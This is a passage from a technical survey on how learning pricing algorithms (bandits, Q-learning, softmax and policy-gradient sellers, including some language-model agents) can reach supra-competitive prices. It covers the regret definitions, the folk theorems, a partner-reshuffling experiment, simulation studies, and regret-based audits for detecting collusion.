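Hansen and colleagues prove that the extreme case occurs with two prices and no noise. UCB tries each price once in the first two rounds. Whether or not the firms try the prices in the same order, both finish with the same record. Because UCB is deterministic, they then make the same choice in every later round, and neither ever again observes a low price against a high one. The share of rounds at the low price goes to zero. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) reports that Douglas and colleagues (2024) extended this result to all symmetric deterministic bandit algorithms. Two softmax sellers would not stay matched in this way, since their independent draws would soon give them different records.

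UCB's near-optimal regret bound holds only if the profit from each price comes from a fixed distribution. In the two-price logit example, UCB sellers stuck at a price of 1.925 would each have an external regret of 0.03 per round forever.

When Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with an ε-greedy rule that explored in 1% of rounds, prices were competitive at every noise level. In the investment game, coupling persists even at a much higher rate of random exploration. The difference may arise because Hansen and colleagues' learners averaged profits over the whole record, while Banchio and Mantegazza's gave recent rounds more weight, but the larger number of prices could matter too.

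### When exploration stops

Many pricing systems experiment for a while and then use what they have learned. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) analyses Q-learning firms that draw prices from a softmax of their estimates until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest estimate. All estimates start at zero, and profits are never negative. If every firm happens to draw the same profitable high price in each round up to the deadline, the estimate for that price rises above zero while the estimates for all other prices stay at zero. The firms then charge the high price forever, because they never discover that undercutting is more profitable.

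The theorem gives a positive lower bound on the probability of such lock-in. Because the bound counts only this one path, it is at most 1 in 50,000 for two firms and fifteen prices, and the true probability may be much higher. The argument works equally well for the competitive price, so the theorem does not show that lock-in is more likely at high prices. It shows that lock-in can happen when a softmax runs for too short a time, even though the softmax gives every price some chance.

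Baek and colleagues study a simpler system that is closer to ordinary business practice. Each firm tries random prices for a while, then fits a straight-line demand curve to its own prices and sales, leaving out competitors' prices. It charges the price that looks best and refits the curve after every round, but never experiments again.

The firms experiment independently, so their prices are uncorrelated at first and become correlated only afterwards. Suppose demand is 1 − p + 0.5r, where p is the firm's own price and r is its rival's, so the Nash price is 0.67 and the monopoly price is 1. If both firms experimented around 0.50, the best reply is 0.625, so both raise their prices together. Each then sells more than it expected, because its rival has also become more expensive, and it raises its price again. In the limit of little initial noise and a long horizon, both reach the monopoly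 price. If they had experimented around a price between 0.67 and 1, they would have stayed there.

High prices follow whenever firms begin with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price. In a duopoly, at least a quarter of all pairs of average starting prices meet this condition. In simulations that began at 0.66, just below the Nash price, about a quarter of runs stayed near the Nash price and the rest moved close to the monopoly price. Outcomes were closer to competition when the initial prices varied more. Simulations with demand estimates from the Boston rental market also produced high prices, so the result does not depend on identical firms or linear demand.

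In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), similar sellers with noisy sales keep experimenting by adding a random amount to the price that looks best. If the random amounts shrink over time, average prices can settle anywhere in a continuous range. Simulated runs of the same market ended near the Nash price, near the monopoly price and in between. If the amounts do not shrink, the prices before the random amounts are added converge to the Nash price.

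The proof requires exploration to be strong relative to the effect of rivals' prices. This condition seems far too strict, because all 18 simulated markets in the main test violated it by a wide margin and still converged. But permanent exploration lowers profits. In a duopoly with demand 2.5 − p + 0.4r, adding random amounts with a variance of 0.05 to prices costs each seller 0.05 per round, which makes the profit index −0.31 even though prices are centred on the Nash level.

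Wu and Zeevi argue that competition will push sellers towards permanent exploration anyway. A seller whose prices vary much more than its rivals' learns its true best reply, while the rivals generally do not, so each seller has a reason to explore more than the others. A seller does better still by including competitors' prices in its demand model, which leads to the Nash price without permanently losing profit to exploration. The argument is convincing for a seller that compares itself with the best reply to its rivals, but weaker for sellers that care about total profit. In the comparison of strategies, two sellers that ignore each other always explore permanently. This leaves out the case in which both let their exploration fade and end up earning more than the Nash profit.

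### The Persistent Partners experiment

If high prices come from estimates that drift together, they should depend on whether the same learners keep meeting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment. The hypotheses and analysis were registered in September 2026, before the first run that counted towards the results.

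Four agents, split into two pairs, set prices in the standard logit duopoly for 8,000 rounds, using a grid of 33 prices. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set the price, and the language model could not override the table's top choice. In half of the runs, the pairs stayed fixed. In the others, the experimenters reshuffled them at random about every 50 rounds. They also varied whether agents saw the rival's last price and whether they could exchange short messages. They ran each of the eight combinations five times, which gave 40 runs, or 20 matched comparisons between fixed and reshuffled partners.

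The researchers froze the agents at eight points during training, let each pair settle and recorded the profit index. They then ran a forced-deviation test with an undercut of four grid steps, and measured the rival's price cuts over 25 rounds, minus the cuts that an ordinary best response would produce.

| Result | Estimate (95% interval) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a fixed partner on the profit index, averaged over training | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) | Registered, primary |
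| Effect of a fixed partner on punishment beyond a best response, in grid steps summed over 25 rounds | +1.5 (−1.5 to 4.8) | Registered, inconclusive |
| Change in the index when trained agents with fixed partners face a non-partner | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) | Registered |
| Effect on the index at the end of training, rival's price hidden | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | Post hoc |
| Effect on the index at the end of training, rival's price visible | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) | Post hoc |
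| Effect on the index with plain Q-learning tables, 25 new repetitions | +0.31 (0.27 to 0.34) | Exploratory |

The main effect was positive in all 20 comparisons. The test for punishment had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect that the researchers considered important, so its result is weak evidence either way. In another registered test, the researchers hid the rival's past prices from agents after training and found no clear change in punishment.

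The result with hidden prices is the most informative for the theory, although the researchers did not register that breakdown. An agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot react to a cut, so its frozen strategy contains no punishment. Yet fixed partners had an average index of 0.53, against 0.23 for reshuffled ones, and average resting prices of 1.66 against 1.58. When the rival's price was visible, much of the effect over all of training came from fixed partners reaching high prices sooner. Hiding the price also gave the agents a smaller table to learn, which may have contributed to the difference.

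The effect appeared in all 25 new repetitions with plain Q-learning tables. With only two agents, reshuffling always produced the same pair, and the effect vanished. Giving each agent one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23 compared with full reshuffling. Giving each agent about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05, and the interval included zero. A learner that used the rival's observed price to update its estimate for every price in every round did not charge more with a fixed partner. These results fit spontaneous coupling, but that last learner still had an index of about 0.3, whereas Arslan and colleagues had predicted prices near the Nash level.

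Coupling also predicts that partners' tables will become similar. They did, most clearly when prices were hidden. But with plain tables and hidden prices, agents that had never met were about half as similar as partners were. Another explanation also fits most of the evidence. An agent with several partners may respond to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than a single partner's. The researchers conclude that the results are consistent with coupling but do not establish it.

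Q-learning mattered as much as the partner. The researchers first trained the language model to set prices by policy gradient, which directly raises the probability of prices that led to higher profits, without a table of estimated values. The model never colluded. They then replaced the language model with a simple table and tried policy gradient again. They counted an outcome as collusive if the profit index exceeded 0.6, the two firms' indices were within 0.3 of each other, and the rival cut its price after an undercut and then recovered in at least half of the trials. None of 265 final outcomes qualified, while Q-learning reached such outcomes on the same table. These tests were not part of the registered study and cover only one training budget. Policy gradient could sometimes preserve collusion that the researchers had installed in advance, so it mainly had trouble finding collusion.

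In an exploratory extension, untrained Qwen2.5 language models set prices from a written prompt. When the prompt omitted the rival's price, they also charged more if they kept the same partner. Models from two other families charged high prices whether or not they kept the same partner.

### Is it collusion?

The frozen agents with hidden prices do not meet the usual definition of tacit collusion, because their strategies don't make undercutting unprofitable. For pairs that had trained together, a cut of four grid steps was immediately profitable in 80% of trials, and the rival never responded. Arslan and colleagues say that these prices are not collusion in the economic sense. Chica and colleagues classify their lock-in as "spurious" collusion, and Wu and Zeevi describe high prices among sellers that ignore one another as "failures to learn".

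The case is less clear while both sellers are still learning, because a lasting price cut can then lose money even without a threat. This happened to the optimiser that faced a no-regret learner. In the two-price example, a seller that switched permanently to 1.473 would gain 0.03 per round until its rival followed, then earn 0.115 per round less than before. Banchio and Mantegazza call this collusion but stress that neither learner intends it.

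"Failure to learn" still seems the better description, because it points to the right remedy. More exploration, fuller feedback or dividing each observed profit by the probability of choosing that price would lower these prices, but a seller that has correctly learned that its rival will punish price cuts has no such error to fix. The description also affects enforcement, because a test that looks only for punishment would miss the high prices in the hidden-price markets, while a search for profitable deviations or a regret audit would flag most of them.

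The firms may still be to blame. Two sellers with poor learning rules can earn more than two with good ones, and Hansen and colleagues point out that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". In that case, any intent to keep prices high would be in the choice of software and would not be visible in the record of prices.

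## What changes when softmax is applied to long-run values?

Suppose a market has two sellers and two possible prices. Each seller earns 3 per round if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In any single round, a seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

Now suppose that the rival charges the high price until the first undercut and the low price forever after. Staying high earns 3 in every round, while undercutting earns 5 once and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of δ, staying high is at least as good if

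3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds whenever δ is at least one half. A patient seller should therefore stay high. Yet its external regret is 2 per round, because the low price would have earned 5 against the high prices that the rival actually charged.

### Regret when rivals react

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition of regret is inadequate when the other side adapts to the learner. They propose policy regret instead. Let uₜ(p₁, …, pₜ) be the seller's profit in round t after it has charged p₁ to pₜ, including any effect of those prices on the rival. The two measures are then

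External regret = maxₚ Σₜ uₜ(p₁, …, pₜ₋₁, p) − Σₜ uₜ(p₁, …, pₜ)

Policy regret = maxₚ Σₜ uₜ(p, …, p) − Σₜ uₜ(p₁, …, pₜ)

External regret replaces one price at a time and leaves the history before it unchanged. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so the rival's reactions change too. If the rival never reacts, the two are equal, as *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) points out. Against the punishing rival they rank the seller's options in opposite order:

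| Seller's behaviour | Profit per round | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always low | 1 | 0 | 2 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no external regret. The first row is a counterexample, with no policy regret but some external regret.

A seller in this market cannot charge high prices without incurring external regret. In each round, the high price earns it 2 less than the low price when its rival's price is high, and 1 less when its rival's price is low. Its regret per round is therefore at least the share of rounds in which it charges the high price. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) use a similar fact in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* to design an audit, based on swap regret, that sellers colluding on high prices cannot pass.

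Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only its own payoffs can guarantee vanishing policy regret against a rival with unlimited memory. In the two-price market, for example, a seller may face a rival that punishes an undercut forever or one that always charges the high price. The seller cannot tell which it faces until it first undercuts. It loses 2 in every round it waits if the rival is harmless, and about 2 in every round after the first undercut if the rival punishes. No matter when it chooses to undercut, its policy regret averages about 1 per round across the two rivals.

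The guarantee is possible if the rival reacts only to a limited number of recent prices. Arora and colleagues modify an ordinary no-regret algorithm so that it repeats each choice for a block of rounds longer than the rival's memory and treats the block as a single round. Suppose the rival copies the seller's previous price and blocks last 100 rounds. A block at the high price earns 297 or 300, depending on the price in the previous block, and a block at the low price earns 100 or 104. A softmax rule over block totals, corrected for bandit feedback, would learn to keep its price high. But if both sellers use this method and their blocks start together, neither reacts within a block. Each block is then a long round of the stage game, and both learn to charge the low price.

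### The same formula with different scores

A seller can also allow for reactions by scoring each price by all the profit that it leads to. Let s stand for the current situation, such as the prices of the previous round, and suppose that the seller has a belief about what its rival does in each situation. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, use a seller that maximises discounted profit plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices in every round. Its strategy solves the entropy-regularised Bellman equations:

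Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + τ H(π(s))

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of charging price a in situation s, P gives the probability of each next situation, V(s) is the value of situation s, and H is Shannon entropy. Q and V depend on each other, so the seller starts with any guess for V and applies the three equations repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most δ, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. Soft actor-critic agents learn an approximate solution to these equations from experience.

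The second line is the softmax rule. Putting it into the third gives

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

which is the function φ from the derivation of Follow-the-Regularised-Leader, with long-run values in place of accumulated profits. The two rules compare as follows:

| | FTRL with entropy | Entropy-regularised Bellman equations |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a price | Sum of its past stage-game profits | Its profit now plus discounted future value |
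| Rival in the score | Past prices, held fixed | A strategy, including reactions |
| Choice rule | Softmax of scores | Softmax of scores |
| Entropy term | Today's mixture | Today's mixture and all future ones |
| Temperature | Rises with √T | Fixed |
| Guarantee | Low external regret against any rival | Nearly optimal if the belief about the rival is right |

The bonus for randomness reduces the seller's discounted profit by at most τ log N/(1 − δ), or τ log N per round. A softmax over average payoffs with a fixed temperature has the same bound on its regret. That bound holds for any sequence of rival prices, whereas the bound for long-run values assumes that the seller has predicted its rival's strategy correctly.

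The effect of the new scores is large. Solving the equations for a seller facing the punishing rival, at a temperature of 0.5 and before any undercut, gives these values:

| Discount factor | Score of high price | Score of low price | Probability of high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.6 | Almost 100% |

Every row uses the same formula and temperature. At a discount factor of 0.6, the seller would still start a permanent price war after about eight rounds on average, because it has a 12% chance of undercutting in each round.

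### Exponential weights on long-run values

The scores in the Bellman equations are forecasts of long-run value, whereas FTRL's scores are running totals of past payoffs. Natural policy gradient, a training method from reinforcement learning, combines the two by keeping running totals of long-run values.

Suppose that a softmax strategy has a separate parameter for each price in each situation. Apart from a constant factor of 1/(1 − δ), the gradient of long-run profit for price a in situation s is

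d(s) π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the seller spends in situation s, and Q and V now leave out the entropy bonus. Ordinary policy gradient follows this slope, so the parameter for a price that the seller rarely charges hardly moves. Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the choice probabilities change, and this cancels d(s)π(a | s). The correction in EXP3 removes a similar imbalance.

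With a step size of η, each update multiplies the probability of price a by exp(η[Q(s, a) − V(s)]/(1 − δ)) and rescales. V(s) is the same for every price, so it drops out. Starting from equal probabilities, the strategy after T updates is

π(a | s) ∝ exp( η/(1 − δ) · Σₜ Qₜ(s, a) )

This is exponential weights, run separately in each situation, with a temperature of (1 − δ)/η on accumulated long-run values.

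The regret bound for exponential weights then applies in each situation, but turning it into a bound on total profit takes another step. Let π* be the best strategy against a rival whose own strategy is fixed. Its advantage over the seller's strategy at update t is

V* − Vₜ = 1/(1 − δ) · Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ [π*(a | s) − πₜ(a | s)] Qₜ(s, a)

where d*(s) is the share of discounted time that π* would spend in situation s. The inner sum, averaged over updates, is at most the seller's regret in that situation. Since the weights d*(s) are the same at every update, low regret in every situation means that the seller's strategies are close to the best one on average. With δ = 0.95, the resulting bound per round is 20 times the stage-game bound after the same number of updates, because long-run values can be 20 times as large as profits.

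If the rival is learning too, the weights change between updates. A price war may be common against one version of the rival's strategy and very rare against another. The seller's mistakes during price wars can then cancel out in an unweighted average even though they occur mostly in the periods when price wars are common, so low regret in each situation no longer implies a good overall strategy. Even a bound that solved this problem would take the sequence of rival strategies as given and would not account for how the rival's learning responds to the seller's.

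### Foresight and recall

Nisan and Zerah trace the difference between Q-learning and domination-avoiding learners to this change of score. In the two-price market, the low price has earned more in every round so far. A domination-avoiding learner must therefore almost stop charging the high price, even if the high price brings more profit later. Nisan and Zerah compare such a learner to a child who fails the marshmallow test by taking one treat now instead of waiting for two. A Q-learning seller can learn that a price cut is likely to lead to price competition, and so avoid the cut.

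Foresight has this effect only if the seller's strategy can respond to the past. *Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise model of this connection. Each seller remembers the last m rounds and counts how often every seller has charged each price after each history of that length. It assumes that all sellers, itself included, will keep following these frequencies. It then calculates the discounted value of each price it could charge now and draws its price from a softmax of those values. Patrick Chang's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic collusion*, contains an earlier version of the model.

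With no recall, today's price cannot affect anyone's later behaviour. Future profit then adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the model reduces to ordinary smooth fictitious play however patient the sellers are. With recall but a discount factor of zero, the model becomes a separate smooth fictitious play for each history, and sellers still favour the low price in each one. Only sellers with both recall and a positive discount factor can learn that undercutting brings punishment.

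### Which outcomes can these sellers reach?

Folk theorems for repeated games state, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They assume players know the equilibrium strategies from the start and do not explain how players would find them.

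Cartea and colleagues prove a folk theorem for sellers who learn by the softmax rule just described. If the sellers have enough recall, are patient enough and make few enough mistakes, they have a positive probability of learning strategies whose average payoffs are close to any target of this kind. The strategies are nearly subgame perfect, meaning that no seller could gain much by changing its strategy after any history, including one that calls for it to punish another seller. This is tacit collusion in the full sense, and the rule that can produce it directly extends a softmax rule that has a near-no-regret guarantee when recall is zero.

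The theorem assumes that sellers observe each other's actions, know their own payoffs and have the same length of recall. It also requires the stage game to be a potential game, in which a single function gives every player's gain from changing its action. The two-price market and quantity competition with linear demand are both potential games, but the standard logit pricing game is not. Suppose firm 1 can choose a price of 1.473 or 1.925, and firm 2 a price of 1.473 or 1.70. Firm 1's gain from raising its price is 0.015 larger when firm 2 charges its higher price than when it charges its lower one. Firm 2's gain is 0.080 larger when firm 1 charges its higher price. In a potential game, these two increases would be equal.

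*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) drops that restriction and proves similar theorems for Q-learning and for a family of gradient-like methods in any finite repeated game. These results cover logit pricing, but they allow a very wide range of outcomes in that market. On the standard grid, a firm whose rival always charges the lowest price can still earn 0.204 per round. For sufficiently patient firms with enough recall, the theorem therefore allows any equal division of profit with an index between about −0.17 and 1, which includes competitive pricing. By contrast, softmax sellers that accumulate stage-game profits converge to the Nash price in the same market, or within a grid step of it.

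Profit in the theorem of Cartea and colleagues also differs somewhat from what an observer would measure, because it is discounted from a round in which prices are already high. Suppose each seller charges the high price if both did so in the last round, charges the low price otherwise, and makes a mistake 1% of the time. One mistake ends a run of high prices, and a new run starts only if both sellers make a mistake in the same round. In the long run, both charge the high price in just 0.5% of rounds, and average profit is 1.04. Discounted profit, as defined in the theorem, is about 2.7 at δ = 0.9.

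Chang warns that sellers using such strategies would spend much of their time in the punishment phase. With softmax choices, this depends on the discount factor δ, because sellers make a mistake less often the more it costs them. Undercutting during a spell of high prices costs a seller (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ), while charging the high price during a price war costs only 1. However, a price war ends only when two of these smaller mistakes happen at once. As the temperature falls, sellers therefore spend nearly all their time at high prices if δ is above two thirds, and in price wars if δ is between one half and two thirds. At δ = 0.9, undercutting costs 16, so 1% is far too high an estimate of how often a seller would do it by mistake.

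Win-stay, lose-shift is a more forgiving strategy that would restore high prices sooner, because sellers return to the high price after one round in which both prices are low. In this market, it narrowly fails to deter undercutting, because undercutting gains 2 and one round of punishment costs only 2δ.

### Where does learning have to start?

A positive probability of reaching the target equilibrium can still be very small. Cartea and colleagues find a high probability only for sellers whose beliefs start near that equilibrium and change slowly. Beliefs change slowly when the seller has a large stock of past observations or when the firm has programmed in a strong initial belief. Chang suggests that authorities could examine these initial settings, because a firm that starts its software near a collusive equilibrium, rather than from random or standard values, may have intended the outcome.

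Chang also solved the learning equations numerically for a market with two prices, assuming that both sellers start with the same strategy. His softmax belief learners always ended in one of two equilibria: permanent low prices, or high prices backed by punishment. As the discount factor rose, more starting points led to the high-price equilibrium. Q-learning with softmax choices reached the punishing strategy from more starting points than belief learning did, but it also settled on strategies that are not equilibria, including always charging the high price without any punishment.

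The Q-learning theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues depends even more on the starting point. Their sellers choose the price with the highest estimated value instead of using softmax, and explore at random with a probability that shrinks over time. If the estimates start close enough to those of a collusive equilibrium, the sellers keep following its strategies with high probability. The proof makes exploration so rare that the estimates almost always recover from one mistake before the next occurs.

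Suppose that in the two-price market δ = 0.9 and the sellers use the punishing strategy with one round of recall. To guarantee that they keep to it with at least 90% probability, the proof requires an exploration probability of roughly 0.00001/t in round t. Over a million rounds, the two sellers together would then make an average of 0.0003 exploratory moves. The proof's constants are conservative, so collusion would probably survive more exploration than this. Still, the theorem shows that sellers can keep a collusive strategy they have nearly learned already, but it doesn't show that they can find one.

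Their second theorem is closer to the no-regret theory, because it includes the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time limit of exponential weights. If the probability xᵢ of option i is proportional to exp(Uᵢ/τ), and the total Uᵢ grows at the rate uᵢ, differentiating gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ)/τ

An option gains probability in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. In the theorem, however, an option is a plan that specifies a price after every history the seller can remember. The sellers choose their plans, play one repeated game with them, update their probabilities, and then play another.

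Consider sellers who know only two plans, "always low" and "high until someone undercuts, then low". With δ = 0.9, the total discounted profits are:

| Own plan | Rival punishes undercuts | Rival is always low |
|---|---|---|
| Punish undercuts | 30 | 9 |
| Always low | 14 | 10 |

If both sellers start with the same probabilities, the punishing plan takes over whenever its initial probability is above 1/17, or about 6%. At δ = 0.6, the threshold is 50%. Exponential weights over these plans has no external regret, but the sellers can still learn to collude because comparing whole plans takes the rival's punishment into account. A no-regret guarantee rules out tacit collusion in this market only if the options are single prices.

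A real seller probably could not run this calculation in full. With fifteen prices and one round of recall, there are 15²²⁶ complete plans, or about 10²⁶⁶. Relative to the range of payoffs, the regret bound would be only about 15 times as large as for a choice among the fifteen prices alone, because it depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. But no computer could store a weight for every plan. Practical policy gradient methods instead estimate the direction of improvement from sampled play. The theorem allows for such estimates, but again guarantees convergence only from a starting point near the target.

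### When exploration selects collusion

Wang and Wu obtain a much stronger conclusion, that collusion is inevitable under certain conditions, by adding a particular rule for exploration. Learning takes place in long epochs, and it repeats four steps:

1. Each firm holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and plays the softmax strategy that solves the Bellman equations for that belief.
2. At the end of the epoch, a firm may test whether what it observed fits the belief.
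3. If the test rejects the belief, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm still replaces it with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number and f rises with the firm's expected long-run profit V.
4. Each firm calculates its new strategy and the next epoch begins.

Testing removes combinations of beliefs that do not fit actual behaviour, and the remaining ones are all close to equilibria. The third step chooses among them. Suppose f is average profit per round and ξ is 0.01. In the two-price market, a firm earning 1 would abandon a correct belief in 1% of its tests, and a firm earning 3 would do so in one test out of a million. Low-profit outcomes therefore end much sooner than high-profit ones. Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, the firms spend almost all epochs in the outcomes that maximise the lowest f(V) of any firm, because the firm with the lowest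 f(V) is the most likely to abandon its belief.

The result applies to repeated Cournot competition. If firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe one another's output accurately enough, suitable learning parameters keep the lowest profit among the firms above the Cournot–Nash benchmark in every long-run outcome. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. Longer recall never lowers the selected value of f(V), because a firm with more recall can still use any strategy that needs less.

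Softmax alone does not produce this selection. Adding 10 to the score of every price leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged, so a firm using plain softmax does not experiment less when all its options become more profitable. The collusive result comes from the link between high profit and low exploration that Wang and Wu build into the third step. They also show that giving each firm a different f can shift the outcome towards particular firms. The assumption that firms explore less when profits are high may be more realistic for managers than for pricing software, since managers have a reason to replace their software when profits are disappointing and can leave it alone when they are satisfied.

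Another obstacle is that each epoch must be extremely long, because the test must make errors even more rarely than firms explore. With the numbers above, the theorem requires fewer than one error in 10²⁰ tests. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method also needs information about the game, coordinated epochs and restarts, and that it scales poorly as recall grows. Independent firms would be unlikely to meet these conditions without some arrangement between them.

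The theorems differ in what they require and in what they deliver:

| Result | Games covered | Starting point | Exploration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartea and colleagues | Potential games | Near the target for a high probability | Softmax at a fixed low temperature | Each target has a positive probability |
| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, Q-learning | All finite games | Near the target | Random, with a vanishing probability | Sellers probably stay at the target |
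| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, replicator | All finite games | Near the target | From each seller's own mixture of plans | Sellers probably converge to the target |
| Wang and Wu | Cournot competition for the collusion result | Anywhere | Less likely at higher profits | Profits above Cournot–Nash in the long run |

A forecast would need to include how often sellers collude and how long they take to do so. Making one from the first three results would require data on the initial values that firms give their software and on the share of those values that leads to each equilibrium. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave both that share and the speed of convergence to future research. The fourth result requires no data on initial values, but its prediction changes if firms explore for reasons unrelated to profit.

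## What do trained pricing and trading agents do in simulated markets?

The theorems about learners with foresight don't show how often such learners collude or how long they take to do so. Simulations can show both, but only for particular programs and starting values. Nearly all the pricing and trading programs that researchers have trained violate at least one of the four conditions for the no-regret guarantee, which concern a program's scores, its temperature, its view of rivals and its continued updating. Some of these programs end up with high prices backed by punishment, and others with high prices but no punishment.

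### Q-learning in the logit market

The best-known simulations are those of Calvano and colleagues. Their Q-learning seller treats each pair of previous prices as a separate situation, so with 15 prices its table holds 3,375 estimated values. After charging price a in situation s and earning a profit of π, the seller changes one value:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the new situation, b ranges over the prices the seller could charge next, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

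The second term in the bracket lets a seller learn not to undercut. If both sellers charge 1.925 forever, that price is worth 0.3375/0.05 = 6.75 to each. Undercutting at 1.66 earns 0.412 at once, but it is worth less overall if it lowers the value of the next situation from 6.75 to below 6.67, a drop of little more than 1%.

Exploration was ε-greedy, not softmax. In round t, the seller picked a random price with probability exp(−βt) and otherwise the price with the highest value. With β = 0.000004, the probability of a random pick was 67% after 100,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Softmax exploration appears only in the robustness checks. The program differs from a no-regret softmax rule in its choice formula. It also counts future profits, which depend on what the rival does next, so it does not treat the rival's moves as given. Finally, it learns only about the price it charged, without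 correcting for how often it charges that price.

Calvano and colleagues stopped a run when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on the amount of exploration. The profit index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and at 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

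In the forced-deviation test, a one-round price cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. A typical pair of sellers settled at a price of 1.78. When one seller cut its price, the other dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut, and prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven rounds. Under the logit market formulas, the most profitable undercut is to about 1.61, and a self-interested rival that expected the cut to last would respond with 1.53. The reaction to this undercut is therefore no harsher than an ordinary best response. After a small cut to 1.74, however, the best response would be a drop only to 1.59, so the reaction is harsher than self-interest would require.

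Two control experiments suggest that foresight and memory matter. When δ fell to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that sellers would get by rounding the Nash price up to the next step of the grid. Sellers with no memory also ended only slightly above that level. But learners that cannot react to a rival do not always price so low, as Arslan and colleagues found using agents with hidden prices.

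About half of the main runs ended in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and on average a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found far larger potential gains from switching in their own trained pairs, so we don't yet know how close these programs come to an equilibrium.

### What the critics found

Den Boer and colleagues examined a version with only the Nash and monopoly prices and checked all 256 pairs of strategies. At most three pairs are equilibria: both sellers always charge the low price, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift, which is more forgiving. At δ = 0.95, grim trigger is an equilibrium only when sellers explore in fewer than 52% of rounds, and win-stay, lose-shift only when they explore in fewer than 29%. Sellers who explore heavily cannot learn to collude, because a rival that prices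 at random does not reward high prices or punish low ones.

In 1,000 simulated runs, 41% ended in win-stay lose-shift, 2% in grim trigger, 4% in permanent low prices, and the other 53% in strategies that were not an equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price in about 75% of rounds, far more than the collusive equilibria can account for. A market with fifteen prices might give a different split, but Q-learning can produce high prices in the same market both through collusive equilibria and through strategies that are not an equilibrium.

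Their second objection is that the collusive profits come far too late to matter to a firm with a discount factor of δ = 0.95. The program prices almost entirely at random for the first 165 rounds, and everything after that contributes less than 0.1% of the firm's discounted profit. Raising δ does not solve the problem, since collusive equilibria disappeared from the two-price simulations as δ approached 1. This is a good argument against expecting firms to choose the program, but it matters less to consumers, who would still pay the high prices once they arrived.

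Would a firm do better with a no-regret softmax rule? Den Boer and colleagues let Q-learning compete with a version of Exp3 adapted to discounted profits. With δ = 0.9999, which makes about 85,000 rounds count, the firms' discounted profit indices were:

| Own program | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The choice of software is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but two firms using Q-learning earn more than two using Exp3. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Q-learning because, at this experiment's exploration rate, the Q-learning seller was still choosing at random in at least 71% of rounds when the count stopped. It was still in training, so the result does not show that Exp3 would beat a fully trained Q-learning seller.

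Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose work both den Boer and colleagues and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* discuss, let Q-learning sellers update the value of every price in each round, using estimates of what the other prices would have earned. The sellers learned much faster, and prices typically went to the Nash level. This full feedback is one condition of the no-regret guarantee, and providing it removed most of the increase in prices above the Nash level.

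### Soft actor-critic and PPO

Soft actor-critic is closer in form to a softmax rule. One neural network, the critic, estimates long-run values, and another, the actor, turns the situation into a probability distribution over prices. If the actor could produce any distribution, training would lead it to a softmax of the critic's values, as in the entropy-regularised Bellman equations. In practice it can only produce normal distributions, so it approximates this softmax.

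The version in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* maximises average profit per round without a discount factor, so profits that arrive late still count. It adjusts the temperature τ automatically, raising it when the actor's choices become less random than a set target and lowering it when they become more random. The temperature therefore doesn't follow the kind of schedule the guarantee requires. The guarantee would not hold even with a better schedule, because the scores also include future profits and the rival's reactions.

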